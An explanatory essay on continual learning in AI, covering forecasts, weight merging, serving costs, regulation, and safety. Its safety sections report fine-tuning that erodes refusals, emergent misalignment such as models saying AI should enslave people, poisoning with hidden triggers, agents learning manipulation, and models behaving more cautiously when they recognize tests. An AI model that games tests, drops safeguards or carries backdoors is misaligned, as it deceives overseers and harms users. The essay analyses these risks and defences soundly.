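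*Continual Learning Exam* proposes a different scale, which ranks agents in five tiers by how much they decide for themselves. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what the agent learns and when. In the highest, the agent chooses its own research problems. The paper places current products such as Codex in the lowest tier, with signs of the second tier. An agent could rank high on this scale and still forget a lot, so the tiers don't replace tests of retention.

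### Forecasts of a solution

Several people have put dates on continual learning, usually for something like the second grade:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What would be hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas | Solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026 | What counts as satisfying |
| Patel, June 2025 | 50% by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Whether it works for every such job |
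| Kokotajlo, replying to Patel | 50% by the end of 2028 | The same |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About ten years to fix several weaknesses, including this one | When each weakness counts as fixed |
| Ilya Sutskever, November 2025 | 5 to 20 years until a system learns as well as a person | Which kinds of learning to compare |
| Patel, December 2025 | 5 to 10 years to reach human level | What human level means |

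Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, was describing a system that would later become superhuman. The last row comes from a summary of Patel's narrated essay, *What are we scaling?* (2025).

Patel's June forecast is the easiest of these to check because he gives an example. After six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He could hire one of each and have people compare their work without knowing which is which. But this would test only one job, and the forecast covers all white-collar work.

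Patel and Kokotajlo disagree by about four years, but Brier scores for their stated forecasts can't show who was more accurate, because a 50% forecast gets the same penalty whatever happens. Comparing them would require both people's probabilities for the same year. For example, if Kokotajlo had said 65% for the end of 2030 and Patel 40%, success by then would give them penalties of 0.12 and 0.36, respectively.

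LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) survey asked 277 experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would agree at the end of 2030 that each item on a list was a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. A later vote will settle the answer, so nobody has to define a solution, but the vote will measure opinion. If notes and long contexts become good enough, panelists may stop calling a limitation serious even though models still can't learn safely by updating their weights. They may also apply a stricter standard in 2030 than they would have in 2025.

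In spring 2026, experts on the LEAP panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The survey defined it as AI that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. If matching professionals at this work requires learning on the job, these experts should expect human-level continual learning by about the same time or earlier. But an expert who agrees with Amodei that continual learning may be unnecessary could expect general intelligence by the same date and continual learning much later, so the survey doesn't show when experts expect continual learning.

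## What a breakthrough would change

The effects of a breakthrough would depend on which of the three grades of solution it achieved. Safe periodic updates would mainly keep models current. If Patel is right that notes and long contexts are inadequate substitutes for continual learning, a system that steadily learns one job could take over work that they handle badly. Merging what many copies have learned could improve AI at many jobs at once, but it could spread mistakes just as quickly.

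### Systems that learn one job

Suppose the hospital's agent learned every clinic's habits as well as an experienced pharmacist does. The agent would improve each month, but the hospital would find it harder to change suppliers. Programmers can now easily switch from OpenAI's Codex to Claude Code partway through a project. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel compares giving up a system with months of experience to firing an employee and training a new one. He expects AI companies to earn much higher margins as a result.

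Suppose an experienced agent saves a hospital $10,000 a month more than a new one would, and a new one would close the gap steadily over six months. Switching would then cost the hospital about $30,000 in lost savings, so the current supplier could charge up to that much extra before the hospital had a reason to leave. The supplier could do this only if the hospital couldn't take the agent's lessons with it. If the lessons are stored in text files, the hospital could give them to a competitor's agent, so learning in the weights would make switching much harder than notes do.

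If models could learn from use, companies would also benefit from releasing them earlier. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it publicly until June. A competitor with a weaker model could have spent those four months learning from customers, so companies would have a reason to shorten safety testing.

Some jobs may not need a breakthrough. In comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt argued that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks. But someone has to set up training and scoring for each task, whereas a new employee learns without either.

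### Merging the lessons of many copies

Patel's boldest claim, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is that human-like continual learning might bring a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even without further progress in algorithms, because one model could combine what all its copies learn on the job. If 100,000 copies worked around the clock, they would gather 2.4 million hours of experience a day. At about 2,000 hours a year, a full-time employee would need 1,200 years to work that much, and the merged model could start the next day with all of that experience.

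Continual learning already exists in a narrow form. The coding tool Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company updates Tab several times a day (Wilf-Townsend, 2025, *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*), training it on whether users accept its suggestions. In September 2025, the company announced that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Tab has one small task and gets feedback within seconds, whereas most jobs involve many tasks and slower feedback.

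Merging weights directly is hard because averaging them dilutes what each copy learned. Suppose two copies of the earlier two-weight model start at (0, 0). One learns to output 1 for the input (1, 0) and ends at (1, 0). The other learns to output 1 for the input (0, 1) and ends at (0, 1). Averaging them gives (0.5, 0.5), which outputs 0.5 for both inputs, so half of each lesson is lost even though the lessons don't conflict. With 1,000 copies that each learned something different, averaging would leave a thousandth of each lesson.

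Adding the changes instead gives (1, 1), which gets both inputs right. But if both copies had learned the same lesson and ended at (1, 0), adding would give (2, 0) and an answer of 2 instead of 1. Averaging works when the lessons are identical and adding works when they are unrelated, but real lessons partly overlap. A developer can avoid the problem by pooling the copies' records and training one model on all of them, but that is ordinary retraining with better data.

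Some lessons also contradict each other. One hospital may want its agent to list every suspected allergy, while another wants only confirmed ones. The merged model has to learn which rule each hospital wants, and a new hospital may want neither.

Feedback from real work is often weak. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists the signals companies usually have: whether a customer accepted a solution, whether an employee edited a draft, and whether the result passed compliance checks. A pharmacist who doesn't notice a missing allergy will accept the agent's list, and the model will learn from a wrong answer that looks right.

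A developer can protect confidential work by adding noise during training, which limits each customer's influence on the merged model and makes secrets hard to extract. But the noise also removes any lesson that only one customer taught, such as the layout of Northside's letters. Common lessons survive, but ordinary retraining already picks up many of those.

A customer could also plant a bad lesson on purpose. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 malicious documents were enough to give a language model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion weights. The trigger only made the model write gibberish, but a merged model would learn from text by millions of strangers.

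### How fast a merged model would improve

Patel expects diminishing returns from continual learning. In a passage that readers discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies at work. Suppose the error rate falls in proportion to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of copies. A million copies would then make a quarter as many errors as one copy, and reducing errors to a quarter of that level would take a trillion copies. The exponent is illustrative, since nobody has measured it.

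An explosion would need a feedback loop in which a better model attracts more work, and that work improves the model. With this exponent, doubling the number of copies removes about 7% of the errors. The loop would speed up only if 7% fewer errors doubled the demand for copies again. That might happen just as a model becomes good enough to replace people in a large occupation, but it couldn't continue once the model was doing most of the available work. A large one-time rise in ability seems more likely than an explosion, unless the merged model also gets better at AI research.

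One reader objected that returns would fall more slowly in jobs with many rare situations. The reader argued that even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would see something important that the others had missed. How fast returns fall probably differs between jobs, so merging would help most where rare cases matter and the outcome is easy to check.

Other writers think the present approach will provide most of the gain. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues on his blog Interconnects that continual learning doesn't matter for the current course of AI, because larger systems with more context will become indistinguishable from human learners. Mowshowitz adds that models without continual learning would still transform the economy, since people would reorganize work around what the models can do.

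The disagreement is partly about speed, since regular retraining takes weeks or months. A company could test Lambert's view by giving the same jobs to a merged model and to its next regular release supplied with full notes. If the regular release achieved 90% of the merged model's improvement, the breakthrough would be worth little.

### What separate weights would cost

A provider can currently serve customers cheaply because all the customers use the same weights. To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do about two operations with each. Reading a weight takes far longer than doing the operations, so the chip reads each weight once and uses it for a batch of many customers at the same time.

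An Nvidia H100 chip reads roughly 3.5 trillion bytes and does roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second. At those speeds, reading a model's 70 billion one-byte weights takes 20 milliseconds. The calculations for one customer's next token take only 0.07 milliseconds, so a chip with a single customer spends more than 99% of its time waiting for weights. With 200 customers in the batch, the calculations take 14 milliseconds, which fits within the time for one reading, so the chip produces 200 tokens in the time it would otherwise take to produce one.

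If every customer had separate weights, the chip would have to read a different 70 gigabytes for each. The provider could give each customer a chip, but then 200 chips would do the work that one did before. LoRA's small added matrices are a compromise. If each customer's matrices add 0.8% to the model, as in the earlier example, they take up 0.56 gigabytes. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, and ignoring the memory that conversations take up, the 200 customers would need:

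| Arrangement | Weights to store | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| One shared set | 70 GB | 1 |
| A shared set plus LoRA matrices for each customer | 182 GB | 3 |
| A separate full set for each customer | 14,000 GB | 200 |

Many leading models are sparse, meaning each token uses only some of the weights. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. A large batch still needs nearly all of the weights, but each customer adds fewer calculations, so it takes even more customers to keep the chips busy. The same arithmetic gives about 5,200 customers. Patel's rough estimate is more than 2,400, with a penalty of at least a hundredfold for serving one customer alone.

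A large company whose staff and agents generate thousands of streams of text at once could fill a batch by itself, so it could afford its own continually updated weights. Individuals and small firms would more likely get notes or LoRA matrices. Customers of a merged model all share one set of weights, which avoids the cost of serving partly filled batches and gives AI companies another reason to merge lessons instead of keeping them separate.

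### Whether good behavior survives further training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest. Further training can weaken this behavior, as it can any other ability, even when the new data are harmless. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary questions and answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights.

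Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, also raised the share of responses rated most harmful from 1.8% to 88.8%. The models tested were from 2023, and later safety training may hold up better, but a system that learns from users would go through far more than one round of fine-tuning.

Narrow training can also change a model's conduct on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On eight selected open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none. Fine-tuning on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security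 class. The model seems to have learned what kind of assistant it was as well as how to write insecure code.

The effect can be larger with other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered the average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

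It is hard to find out which behavior has changed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from fine-tuning on a narrow task was broad but varied widely between questions. Changing the learning schedule didn't improve alignment without hurting performance on the narrow task. However, the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterward, so testers may be able to use it to choose better questions.

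These experiments used data that the researchers had chosen, and learning from real work might do less harm. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that jobs can also reward bad conduct. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. An agent that learns from sales figures might also learn to manipulate people, and developers couldn't check its training data in advance as they do now.

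Preventing forgetting would solve only part of this problem. The Alpaca dataset contains few refusals, so a model fine-tuned on it may simply forget how to refuse, and methods that protect old abilities should help. But if users reward an agent for giving in when they argue with a refusal, it learns to give in, and a perfect continual learner would learn this well.

Freezing the weights isn't a complete defense either. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) cites a study of "misevolution", in which safety declined as agents updated themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent saved records of its past work and consulted them later. It went from refusing about 99% of harmful requests to refusing about 54%, although its weights never changed. People can at least read text memories and delete the bad ones.

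Agents might also change their goals by thinking about them. A model trained to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and it may conclude that one should always take priority. Today that conclusion is usually lost when the conversation ends. An agent that saved it would act on it in later work, and copies with a shared memory would adopt it too. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and how often it would happen depends on how firmly developers can train a model's character beforehand.

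### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test measures a model as it was when tested. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Most users who object to its refusals turn out to have good reasons, so it refuses less. It may also learn to recognize test questions by their formal style and behave more cautiously when it sees them.

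Such drift can be too slow to notice from one day to the next. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and each day's learning lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.02. The next day's rate is 98.98%, and testers would need about four million prompts for each version to detect the difference reliably. After 30 days the rate is 98.2%, and about 3,300 prompts are enough to distinguish it from the original. After 180 days it is 73%. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one they approved, because comparing it with the previous day's version would miss a gradual decline.

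Oxford AIGI suggests automatically retesting a model once it moves more than a set distance from its tested state. That distance is hard to measure. A limit based on an average over typical prompts, such as the KL divergence described earlier, would catch gradual drift. But it could miss a planted trigger that affects one prompt in a million, because such a trigger hardly changes the average.

Another proposal is to log every update, so that investigators can find out when a fault began. Logs also make rollback more useful. If a developer discovers in June that the model picked up a bad lesson in March, returning to the March version alone would erase three months of learning. Logs let the developer retrain that version on everything since then except the bad data, though this still takes time and computation.

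*Physical AI* (2026) recommends that robots not update themselves while they work. Instead, the developer records their successes, failures and human takeovers, trains a new version separately, tests it on new and old tasks and on safety rules, and releases it only if it passes. This is essentially how to make periodic updates safely, but if testing takes two weeks, every lesson arrives at least two weeks late. If 1,000 customers each had separate weights updated monthly, the developer would also need to run 12,000 tests a year. *Learning on the Job* cites repeated safety testing as one reason to keep the weights frozen and store lessons in an outside memory.

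Developers could also block some updates. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a model should not learn from any output that a monitoring program has rejected, and that developers could add a little character training each day. It also predicts that companies will keep agents with unlimited weight updates mostly in-house and sell tested snapshots. But if open-source developers released more capable agents without such limits, companies would be under pressure to do the same.

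Frequent testing poses a problem because a model that learns from everything may learn from the tests. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, compares this to mixing training data with test data, which students of machine learning must never do. Testers can avoid the problem by testing a copy of the model and then deleting the copy.

Oxford AIGI also hopes that researchers can monitor a model's internal mechanisms. If they knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, for example, a program could check those features after each update and perhaps detect a change before it showed in the model's behavior. No such tools are ready yet. In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan similarly notes that many current methods for testing and aligning models assume one model that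 doesn't change.

### Using further training to correct faults

Easier updates could also improve safety. When a model misbehaves in a situation its developers didn't foresee, they usually add an instruction to its standing prompt or wait for the next version. With safe updates, they could retrain it on the new situation within days and keep the correction.

Some experiments suggest that correcting a model can take little data. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored the behavior of an emergently misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. Changing a model's internal activity while it runs, without training, worked less well. In an experiment with financial advice, it raised honesty above its original level, to between 75% and 79%, but the model still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time.

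These researchers knew the model had a fault and could measure whether they had fixed it. In ordinary use, noticing a fault is the hard part, especially if the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. It is also unclear whether methods that teach new skills well would be equally good at teaching better conduct. It is often harder to tell whether a model has become more honest than whether it has learned to fix software.

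### Laws written for finished products

The EU's AI Act already has rules for some systems that keep learning. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must show that it meets the law's standards before selling it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes that a system makes as it continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the original documents. Article 15 adds that developers must guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the input for its later learning.

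The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A company normally needs a new review when it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for making them, including the data, the retraining method, the tests that an update must pass and the way it will reach users.
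3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans and wants to retrain it for new types of scanner. It might submit a plan to the FDA that allows an update only if the software finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of scans and gives no more false alarms than before. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can release every update that passes. If it wants the software to detect tumors as well, it has to go back to the FDA.

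Both exceptions suit safe periodic updates, because the developer knows what each update is for. They fit a general agent badly, because few of its changes would count as predetermined. For example, nobody could describe in advance what an office assistant will learn from thousands of employees.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and presumes that one poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning by the developer. Wilf-Townsend argues that such thresholds will become less reliable if models gain abilities through use. Betley's experiment produced a large change with little computation, using 6,000 short examples, which is less than a millionth of the text that goes into a leading model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose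 model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation.

A breakthrough would also make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that carefully prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and one insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent has no way to notice the change, and the developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. Regulators might respond by monitoring each customer's version, which would expose a lot of private business.

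Patel concludes that governments shouldn't fix detailed safety rules now, because rules that apply just before release would soon be out of date. If governments want inspections, he prefers monthly or quarterly ones. His argument is good against rules that rely on a single test, but weaker against rules that already apply after release, such as the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems monitor them in use. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for companies to update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

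### What would happen to forecasts

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the best-documented model of AI timelines, has no separate term for continual learning. It extrapolates METR's time horizons and adjusts for computing power, human labor and AI's help with research. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. It relies on intuition to judge whether current methods lack something essential, such as continual learning.

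Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, calls continual learning and learning from few examples the two most plausible limits of current methods. But he doubts that AI research needs either. Regular updates to the weights, large stores of files and learning from all deployed agents might make up for their absence. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues instead that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume, and that it would shorten the path to general AI if no other obstacle appeared.

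The model's dates are very sensitive to other assumptions. With Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2029. If time horizons grow exponentially instead of faster than exponentially, the date moves to 2034. If they grow exponentially but double every four months, as they had recently, the date is 2030. The choice of curve alone therefore changes the date by up to five years, and anything the model leaves out adds further uncertainty.

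How far a breakthrough in continual learning would move a forecast depends on how confident the forecaster is that continual learning is necessary. Suppose a forecaster expects everything else needed to automate office work to be ready in 2030 and continual learning to arrive in 2034, but gives only a 40% chance that it is needed. The average date is then 2031.6. If researchers solved continual learning in 2027, the average would become 1.6 years earlier, at 2030. The median would stay at 2030, because the forecaster already gave that date a 60% chance. A forecaster with the same dates who is 80% sure that continual learning is needed would move the median four years earlier, from 2034 to 2030.

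Recent forecasts leave less time for a breakthrough to matter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that AI would probably be able to replace all human AI researchers at some point in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

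The main reason for the change was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making progress. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. A speedup that large had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model. They mostly extrapolate how much AI contributes to research, without a separate term for continual learning.

A breakthrough would make several familiar trends less useful. METR's time horizons, for example, measure models that have no experience of the project they are working on. In its 2025 paper, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as its regular maintainers did. An agent that had learned a project could gain a similar advantage there without any change in its published time horizon.

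Continual learning would make benchmark scores less useful for forecasting, because forecasters plot them against release dates. A model that learned every day would have a different score each month, and different scores for different customers. Pretraining loss and training computation would leave out everything the model learned after release.

Measures taken from real work would hold up better. Besides time horizons, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up their programmers. It extrapolates uplift by subtracting 1 and estimating how long the remainder takes to double, so a 1.5-fold speedup would grow to 2-fold, 3-fold and 5-fold in equal periods. Continual learning would show up in both measures, but only after customers had begun to benefit from it. To see it earlier, forecasters would need a curve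 showing how a system's error rate falls with its hours on the job, which hardly anyone publishes now.
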